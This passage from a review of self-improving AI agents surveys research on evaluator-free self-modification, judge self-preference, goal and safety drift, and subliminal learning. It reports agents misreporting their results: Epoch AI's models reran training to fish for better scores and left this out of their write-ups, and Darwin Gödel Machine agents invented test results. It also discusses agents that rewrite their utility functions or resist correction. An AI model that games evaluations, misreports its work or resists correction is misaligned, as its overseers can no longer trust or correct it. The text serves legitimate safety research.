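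### Results in coding, papers and proofs

For coding, the researchers kept the benchmark's tests and added an AI code reviewer as a second source of scores. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 23 of the 28 hidden tasks (82.1%), only two more than a search with a fixed evaluator (75.0%). On Polyglot the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, although the fixed-evaluator search used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens.

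The reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed their tests, and the last one took over only after the search had produced its best coder. Shared code is a more likely cause, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected either parts that the coder and the reviewer both used or both roles. Each method had one run on this benchmark, so the gain may also be luck.

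Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the tasks instead of the evaluator. Their agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's way. A hidden test checked whether the agents could write rewards that taught the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five without them.

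Paper writing has no benchmark, but AI reviewers can be tested against past conference decisions. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the writer developed with a fixed reviewer. When the two searches used about the same resources, the Red Queen figure was 38.8%. One panel member came from the Red Queen run, but the gap was similar without it, at 43.7% against 25.7%. But one reviewer accepted only 5% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 86%. The Red Queen papers were more persuasive to AI reviewers, but no human expert read any of the papers, so they may not have been better science.

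The reviewers were also lenient towards AI-written papers. One reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human papers but 64% to 86% of AI papers, depending on the writer. To correct this, when a reviewer was replaced, the researchers collected the AI papers it had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. These rejections counted for a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the rest came from human papers with known decisions.

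The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with both kinds of paper, but similar acceptance rates don't establish that, because nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved acceptance. The new objective also rewards rejecting every AI paper in the collection, good or bad.

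Proof writing was the hardest case. Three AI graders gave scores out of 7 to proofs of 20 Olympiad problems. The table also shows the results without the grader that had developed alongside the Red Queen prover.

| Prover | Average mark | Without the Red Queen grader | Full marks | Without the Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
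| Best Red Queen prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% | 42.5% |

The hand-built system still led on complete proofs. The Red Queen prover's lead in average mark came entirely from its own grader, which gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. This looks like the prover fitting its evaluator, even though that grader agreed with human grades better than the other graders did. When its search cost was closer to that of the fixed-evaluator search, the Red Queen prover did no better than the fixed-evaluator prover. With only 20 problems, all these differences could be due to chance.

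The known answers also limit what an evaluator can learn to reward. If a conference undervalued careful replications, a reviewer that did the same would score well and become the evaluator. Iacob and colleagues suggest that a code reviewer can detect qualities that tests miss, such as whether code is easy to maintain. This is possible on Polyglot, where the known answers were decisions to accept or reject real code changes. On DeepSWE, the known answers were themselves test results, so the best reviewer would only predict whether the code passes. People can add other values through extra objectives, like the one for AI papers, but they have to choose those objectives without known answers to check them against.

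### Learning from earlier edits

Some recent systems don't score candidates on tasks. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) describes an agent that improves itself by studying how it edited itself before. Each round, the agent gets a copy of its own code and records of two earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, commands, results and code changes. It looks for something that went badly, edits the copy to fix the problem, and runs whatever checks it chooses. The edited copy does the next round.

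The search runs two lines of agents in parallel. Agents in one line are told to add missing abilities, and agents in the other are told to get better at changing their approach when something fails. Each line can read the other's latest record. In one run, an agent wrote a tool that shortened long search results by cutting out the middle, which sometimes removed the text the agent was looking for. In the next round, the agent in the other line read the record and changed the tool to show the text around each match. An agent in the first line then reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

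The system does not use a score to decide which version to keep. The remaining safeguards are the agent's own checks, a check that the edited program still has the required form, and a protected program that keeps the language model and spending limits fixed and stores the records. The researchers also contributed some judgement in advance by refining the instructions after reading code changes from trial searches.

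The researchers ran one search with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and one with DeepSeek's V4 models. After ten rounds, they tested both final agents on three benchmarks, without choosing between them.

| Benchmark | Models | First agent | Abilities line | Adapting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
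| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

Ten of the 12 results improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. Many of the changes are small (2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks), but the overall direction is fairly convincing. Yang and colleagues also compared SelfSearch with two searches guided by test scores. SelfSearch did about as well or better in most cases and cost $4.03 with DeepSeek, compared with $7.90 and $8.59 for the other two. However, those searches scored each version on only ten tasks, so luck must have strongly affected which versions were selected, and a search with better tests would be harder to match.

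It is less clear that the records caused the gains. Without them, the average on SWE-bench Verified fell by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, or five and seven fewer successes in 240 attempts. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Most of the new tools, such as those for viewing part of a file or replacing an exact piece of text, resemble designs already known to help coding agents. A model that learned about such designs in training might add these tools even without the records.

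### Reasoning about the code instead of testing it

Ren and colleagues' evaluation-free method, called ELITE, relies on this kind of knowledge more directly. In each round:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names an ability, the limitation in the present code, a mechanism to fix it, and acceptance conditions for a complete implementation.
2. The agent implements each proposal separately, always starting from the incumbent.
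3. A program discards any version that does not compile and load, or that changes forbidden files.
4. The agent compares the remaining versions and rewrites the most useful compatible mechanisms as a single candidate.
5. A stricter program checks the candidate's tool calls and main sequence of steps in prepared scenarios. If it passes, it replaces the incumbent.

The acceptance conditions specify what an edit must do, such as report whether a command failed, but not how much it must help. They go into the instructions for the agent that writes the edit. The checking programs run the same general checks on every version, so they show that the edited version runs but not that it is better.

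Combining mechanisms from different versions can produce a tool that does what no single version could. In one round, one version's command tool reported failures but hung on very long output, while another's could read long output but didn't report failures. The combined tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues measured success after the runs had finished. With DeepSeek, ELITE raised its agent's score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but both had used those tasks for selection. ELITE's result is strong because the tasks were a hidden test for it. ELITE also did better than both on the two benchmarks that none of the three had used. An ELITE run cost about $8, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30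 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Instead of combining mechanisms, one variant tested all seven versions on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best. This raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 91.7%, but its Polyglot score was 62.0%, compared with 69.3% for ELITE. The variant was run only once, but the pattern is what one would expect if selection favoured edits that suited the selection tasks.

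Without the structural checks, ELITE's average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the first agent's 62.7%. ELITE has no archive to return to, so a broken version can damage every later round. In the run examined most closely, the checks let through two updates that lowered the SWE-bench Pro score. The first of that run's five accepted updates accounted for 21.7 of the 26.7 points gained, which suggests that much of the gain came from repairing a crude starting agent. But in a separate run with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE raised an established agent from 71.7% to 83.3%, so it can also improve agents that no longer have obvious faults.

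### Forecasting an edit's effect before testing it

A system can also try to predict a test's result. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to the hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues developed. The forecaster is a program that calls a language model. It reads a proposed edit, the parent's results and the history of earlier edits, then estimates the chance of each possible outcome on each task. In coding, the outcomes are a correct solution, a wrong one, an unfinished run and an empty answer. These forecasts are more useful to an editor than a predicted total, because two failures with the same score may need different repairs.

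The system asks for one revision if

ŷ − b < y

where ŷ is the predicted score, b is the forecaster's average overestimate so far, and y is the parent's actual score. Suppose the parent solved 50% of the tasks, the forecast for the edited agent is 54%, and past forecasts were 8 points too high. The corrected forecast is 46%, so the meta agent sees the forecast and gets a chance to revise the edit. The system then tests the result, whatever the new forecast is.

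Every five rounds, the meta agent also proposes a new version of the forecaster, and the system compares its forecasts with the current version's on the next five edits. The new version replaces the current one only if its task forecasts are more accurate and its errors in forecasting the total score, after removing any constant bias, are no larger. This acceptance rule is unusually clean because the meta agent writes the new version before the outcomes exist.

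Xie and colleagues mainly measure accuracy by the Brier loss, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each of the four coding outcomes a 25% chance scores 0.75. New versions had a lower loss than the incumbent in 19 of 28 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, at least that many wins would happen by luck about 4% of the time. On a fixed set of early edits, the last version's loss was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first's, depending on the subject. This may overstate the improvement, because the meta agent could have seen the outcomes of those edits when it rewrote the forecaster.

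The forecasts were still far from precise. In one published example, an update reduced the loss on later coding edits from 0.617 to 0.595, not very far below the 0.75 that comes from giving every outcome an equal chance. In a test on paper review and robotics, showing the forecaster the edit as well as the parent and the history reduced its loss by 16%, so much of what it predicted came from information about which tasks the parent could already do.

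The search still did better with forecasts. On Polyglot, the best score so far, averaged over 40 rounds, was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. The version with forecasts used over three times as many tokens, and when both versions used the same number, its advantage was 10.9%. On 166 hidden tasks, the selected agents scored a median of 13.25 points higher than the first agent with forecasts, and 5.42 points higher without them.

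Much of this gain may come from giving each edit a second look. When the meta agent revised every edit once without a forecast, the average was about 0.262, so over half of the gain didn't depend on prediction. The remaining difference of 0.044 has a 95% interval from −0.065 to 0.093. In one of the clearest successes, an edit had broken the program's syntax, and the forecaster put the chance of an unfinished run at 88% for every task. The meta agent repaired the edit, but a compile check like ELITE's would have found the same fault with almost no compute.

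### Removing outside evaluation or postponing it

SelfSearch and ELITE decide whether to keep a change without using task scores, so anyone who wants to know whether the final agent is better still has to test it. Testing only the final agent, on fresh tasks, avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. But nothing in the loop reveals a harmful change. ELITE accepted its two bad updates and built on them, although the score later recovered. The Infinity Machine guards against such updates by scoring each edit after similar structural checks, which takes much more computation per edit.

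The Improvement Dynamics Model only delays each test for a forecast, and sometimes for a revision and a second forecast. Its corrections depend on the test results. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces direct outside evaluation of papers and proofs with an evaluator that must pass an outside test. It also still runs ordinary tests on its coders.

Yang and colleagues propose a compromise that they have not yet tried, in which an agent edits itself for several rounds and the result is kept or discarded based on its benchmark score. Testing after every ten edits instead of every one would allow ten times as many tasks per decision on the same budget. A bad edit could be kept because it was grouped with nine good ones, but the decision about the whole group would depend much less on luck.

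## Systems that report progress they have not made

A loop without outside tests has to rely on the system's own account of whether an edit helped. Suppose an agent edits its prompt and wrongly reports that it now solves more tasks. This could happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

| What went wrong | In the example | What an experiment would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent tested the edit once and got a lucky score. | Nothing the agent had seen contradicted its report, and better evidence changes the report. |
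| Biased judgement | The agent reads mixed results generously because the edit is its own. | Its errors lean one way, and the lean changes when only the author changes and the quality stays the same. |
| False report | A second test showed no gain, and the agent's notes say so, but its report says the edit helped. | The agent had the correct information when it wrote the report. |
| Self-deception in the strong sense | A second test showed no gain, but the agent explains it away and builds later versions on the edit. | The agent had the contrary evidence in usable form, kept its conclusion in private reasoning and later actions, and would have dropped it with nothing to gain. |

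An agent that knows its report is false can still act on the truth, for example by quietly dropping the edit, but one that believes the report would act on it.

Fabrication can also lead to honest error. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents invented test results and then relied on them in later steps, in effect mistaking them for real ones.

It is difficult to show what a model knew when it wrote a report. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) requires the model's written reasoning to state both the truth and the choice to depart from it. This criterion is clear but misses cases where the model leaves the truth out of its reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that written reasoning is also not always a reliable sign of a model's final decision.

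Questioning a model afterwards doesn't establish whether it believed its original answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises an experiment that compared a model's answer with its later answer to an easier question. The later answer shows what the model favours when asked the easier question, which may differ from what it believed earlier.

### Do models favour their own text?

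In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries and preferred them to others. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, a correlation that *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) describes as linear. But a model's preference for its own summaries may be correct if those summaries are better.

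Later studies therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. This still leaves a problem, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer and may vote almost at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for this. They replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure:

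excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's wrong answer)

In both cases, the judge compares the wrong answer with the same better answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, an excess of 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B's probability was 35.5%, but its excess was only 0.3 points, so it was simply bad at judging those questions.

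Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The larger Qwen models were among those that still showed self-preference clearly above the control.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 summary experiments. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, 18 to 23 percentage points less often than they chose other models' inferior summaries. This gap may not reflect a bias against their own work, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior, and the control doesn't match how inferior they were. Still, with the control, the experiments no longer showed the original self-preference.

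Judge models do seem somewhat biased towards their own output, especially for code. One proposed explanation is that models favour any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own output. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health one. For code the judge recognised as its own, the ratio was 1.88.

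Models can also share a bias toward model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyses an experiment in which five models described products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. After allowing for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general liking for model-written text, the extra preference for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points.

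These results are evidence of biased judgement, although much of the apparent self-preference came from mistakes by judges that couldn't identify the better answer. They also suggest that using a different model as the judge gives a self-modifying system less independence than one might hope. However, the models in Żatuchin's data are several generations old, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for current ones.

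### An agent that always reported improvement

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested whether outside information matters more than a better judge. Their agent edited a small website to increase signups. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear signup button, page size, number of steps and text length. The simulator ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach it.

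The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first accepted whatever the agent reported as an improvement. The second used a stronger model, which read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. Each method had three runs of six rounds, starting from about 33 signups.

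| What decided | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest signups (average) | Final signups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups stayed flat or fell in 30 of them (56%). In one run that relied on its reports, three sensible changes, such as removing unnecessary steps, raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added social proof, an email box and a customer quotation, and signups fell to 91, although its record showed six improvements in a row.

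The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 38% of those that did. Errors in both directions suggest a lack of information more than leniency. A second task supports this reading. Success in that task meant meeting five written requirements that the model could check in the files, and the model accepted no useless changes. The rule of relying on the agent's reports was still wrong half the time, even though the agent could also have checked the requirements.

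Outside verification clearly helped, but parts of the result follow from the design. A rule that accepts only changes that raise signups will, by definition, score 0% on accepting changes that don't. The rule also has an advantage in the final scores, because they measure the same number it uses to select changes. The 56% depends on how the researchers set up the simulator, which penalised large pages and could have rewarded customer quotations. With three runs per method, the ranking of the final scores is uncertain.

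In one variant, the agent learned only whether the check had accepted its change, not the number of signups. This variant ended at 110.0, so the benefit seems to come mostly from rejecting bad changes rather than from giving the agent better information.

The check can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, signups rose by 7 and the simulator counted the change as an improvement. The stronger model had reasonably objected to the same kind of change because it would add unverified users.

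The evidence suggests that the stronger model made honest errors, but it is less clear for the agent. The agent made its claims before seeing any result, and an agent asked to raise signups will naturally propose changes it expects to work. But it never expressed doubt about a change, even in runs where the check had already rejected several, so it was at least overconfident. Researchers would need to show it the same changes under another author's name to establish that it is biased towards its own work.

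### Epoch AI's research test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents a much harder task and also read their working records. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of training language models further after their initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

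On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which makes even a useless method look better. Epoch's researchers found the reruns by examining the submissions and transcripts, and excluded the resulting gains.

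In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. They explained in detail mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models' reasoning showed the models had used. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out facts that would have changed a reader's conclusion.

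Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but didn't mention SDPO in its account. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up, then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change added little to its score.

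This is the strongest evidence here for false reporting, at least by omission. The models had recorded the relevant facts before they wrote their reports, and their actions matched those records, so the evidence doesn't depend on written reasoning alone. Epoch is more cautious about motive and says intentional cheating, confusion and incoherent behaviour are all possible. The records are evidence against self-deception about the reruns, because the models had correctly described what the reruns would do.

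### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

A model's written reasoning can be misleading. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If a model answered A without the hint and B with it, the hint had changed the answer. They then looked at cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

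They trained probes, which are programs that make predictions from a network's internal activity, to identify the answers that the hint had changed. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did this about as well as GPT-5-nano could after reading all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

In a separate test, probes could identify which answer the hint had suggested. Their accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle and rose again near the end.

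The comparison with and without hints is good evidence of biased judgement, since both correct and incorrect hints changed the answer. It also shows that the written explanation was incomplete. It does not show that the model knowingly gave a false report, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. It does not show self-deception either, because a model that answers A without a hint may no longer favour A when it argues for B, and an expert's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer.

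Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, come closer to testing whether reward can cause such reasoning. They define motivated reasoning as working towards a desired conclusion, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against. This differs from hiding one's reasoning, because reasoning can be slanted from the start and still be recorded accurately.

In one study, researchers trained copies of one model to prefer either safe or risky choices, then gave each copy written principles that asked for the opposite. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to support the choices that training had rewarded. This happened with both the safe and the risky copies, so the reward was probably the cause. The study is evidence of biased judgement, but it meets only part of the test for self-deception, because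 the models were defending a trained preference rather than a factual claim that they had evidence against.

### Is it self-deception?

Park and Choi use the word for any loop that reports progress while outside results stagnate. Their best example is a web service that an autonomous agent loop ran for about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. At some point it identified the stagnation, but it treated this as another useful analysis and continued.

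The word arguably fits here because the system already had the evidence but didn't change its behavior, so more evidence would not have helped. Calling this an error or a lie would miss this. The word also needn't imply consciousness, since researchers can define it by the evidence a system has, the conclusion it keeps and how reward affects that conclusion.

A simpler explanation is that the loop continued because each round met its acceptance rule, which required new analysis. The loop did not have to conclude that signups were rising. When the operators changed the rule to require real results, the loop shifted from analysis to releasing changes in the next rounds. This suggests that the fault was in the rule, though the evidence comes from one anonymous deployment without a control.

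The term "self-deception" also implies a single believer. In many self-modifying systems, one call to a model writes the log, another proposes the edit, and an ordinary program decides whether to keep it. The part that makes the decision may therefore lack evidence that another part has, and calling this self-deception hides that practical problem.

None of the studies establishes self-deception in the strong sense, so "self-deception" is the wrong term for these cases. A direct test would give an agent the same negative result about its own edit and about an identical edit by another system, then vary whether the agent is rewarded for keeping the edit. The term would be easier to defend if the agent rejected the other system's edit but kept building on its own, and did so only when it was rewarded for keeping it.

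## Drift in safety and goals over successive versions

A change to a system can alter its goal as well as its performance. If it alters the goal, whether it counts as an improvement depends on whether the system judges it by the old goal or the new one.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this question in theory. Their agents choose actions to maximise a utility function, and any action can replace that function with another. They compare three kinds of agent:

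- **The hedonistic agent** scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then.
- **The ignorant agent** scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes about itself.
- **The realistic agent** also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how a change will affect its later actions.

In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board, by typing a certain command. Suppose the agent will play 100 games, gets a utility of 1 for each win, and expects to win 60. If it typed the command, it would have no reason to play well and would win about 5.

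| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the trivial goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Indifferent, so it may make the change by accident |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. If a new policy would do worse by the original utility function in some situation that could arise, its expected utility is lower, so the realistic agent rejects it. Any policy the agent accepts is therefore as good as the original by the original utility function, and the same argument applies to the next change. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because it changes its utility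 function only if the change is good by the current function's standards.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what every modification would do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

Preserving a goal is good only if the goal was right. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction, because it judges the correction by its current function and counts it as a loss. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals from people may also have reason to stop learning.

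Working systems rarely have an explicit utility function, but their rules for accepting changes raise the same issue of which version sets the standard. Comparing self-rewarding models by the average score each gives itself would be a hedonistic rule, since each version would be judged by its own standard. A fixed benchmark is closer to the realistic agent's present utility function, but a property the benchmark doesn't measure, such as refusing to write malware, can drift without affecting the score.

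### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. They tested changes to a system's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers).

For changes to weights, the models tested had been trained by Absolute Zero and two other methods. Safety declined in all of them, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in a 200-step run of Absolute Zero, tested every 10 steps. The reward depended only on programming puzzles, so a loss of safety could not lower it. The Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have usually had less training in refusing requests than finished assistants, so they may have had less safety to lose.

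The memory test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that wrote down strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. The workflow test used AFlow, which spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow that scored highest on a coding benchmark. The researchers then asked both systems for malicious code. The last column shows the results with a warning added to the prompt, which told the coding agent to treat memories as references only and the workflow to consider safety when combining answers.

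| | Before | After | After, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Over half of the requests that the memory agent stopped refusing did not lead to a successful attack. In the workflow test, the winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them. On a malicious request, this could mean choosing code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. Neither system measured safety when deciding what to keep. The before-and-after figures do not show when safety declined.

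A separate simulation shows that drift can be sudden. A customer-service agent stored its experiences over 100 rounds, and its behaviour was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The feedback rewarded the change. This was a single run with 10 test questions, so it establishes only that such a collapse can happen.

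The results of two tests involving tools are alarming, but they provide little evidence about drift because neither test compares an earlier version of an agent with a later one. In 25 cases that researchers built around known security weaknesses, agents created a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, with unsafe results in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents imported software with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of it, or 69.0% when told to check for safety.

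### Later tests of the same problem

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran the weight experiment on finished assistants. They trained three models with 1 to 4 billion weights for 500 steps, using Absolute Zero and another self-training method. With the other method, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama. Absolute Zero had a similar effect.

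Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then settled at around 70–75%. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to do further damage, but their curves level off. In a common illustration of drift, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would add up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. That calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, but the losses measured here were much faster at first and then slowed.

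*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accumulated memory affects safety. Seven models collected experience from harmless web and household tasks, then faced harmful requests on three benchmarks. With these memories, attacks succeeded more often in all 21 comparisons. On one web benchmark, the success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the memories with unrelated instructions of equal length left the rates close to their original levels, so the content of the memories caused the increase.

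The memories contained guidance on how to complete tasks but none on when to refuse them. But a higher attack success rate can also reflect greater ability. The researchers read the cases that had turned unsafe on the household benchmark and attributed 18–39% of them, depending on the model, mainly to memories that corrected the format of the agent's output. In those cases, the agent had previously been failing at the harmful task rather than refusing it. Attack success rose early as the agents collected experience and then levelled off, though safety declined further in runs of over 800 steps.

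Two broader tests also found that self-improvement tended to make agents less safe. In *SEABench* (2026), self-improving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for unchanged agents. Self-improvement helped in some cases, since 514 failed only after it and 242 failed only without it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save reusable skills, in 21 combinations of agent and method. Usefulness rose in 15 combinations, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. Ranking methods by usefulness would have missed the harm, because an agent can learn both a useful procedure and an unsafe step from the same successful attempt.

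Drift can also go the right way by accident, as with AIDE², where reward hacking fell although nothing had selected for it.

### The alignment tipping process

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that experience can push an agent past a tipping point, after which it does whatever earns reward and abandons the behaviour it learned in training. In the paper's experiments, the weights stay fixed and each agent sees a record of earlier choices and rewards. Every experience goes into the record, so there is no acceptance rule.

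In the first experiment, agents solved maths problems either by writing code, with a penalty of 0.7, or by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2, so reasoning alone was the better choice whenever the agent could solve the problem without code. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code, gave them experience with easy problems, and tested them on 157 hard ones.

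| Model | Used code: no experience | Used code: five rounds | Accuracy: no experience | Accuracy: five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The agents learned a habit that suited the problems they practised on but not those in the test. Han and colleagues write that code use in the Qwen models fell most sharply between rounds two and three, but in their own figures the largest drop comes earlier for all three models. The numbers look more like a steady decline than a tipping point.

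In the second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, which was rewarded only if enough of them did so. When four were enough, training had cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rates rose again over three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. Experience therefore reinforced or undermined the training depending on whether collusion had succeeded. The word "collusion" also makes the choice sound more harmful than it was, since a published prompt describes it as investing in a shared pool, with everyone gaining if enough agents invest. The fading of a trained preference in such a game is weak evidence that agents would drop a rule against doing harm.

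The third experiment is counter-evidence. Agents bargained over a number, some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model without role training increasingly acted against their roles, while a Qwen model trained with DPO to keep to its role rarely did so in any round.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Successors often train on text that earlier versions wrote, and removing harmful text may not be enough to make this safe. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

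1. A model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love a certain animal and then continues lists of random numbers.
2. A filter removes any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of their set-ups, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

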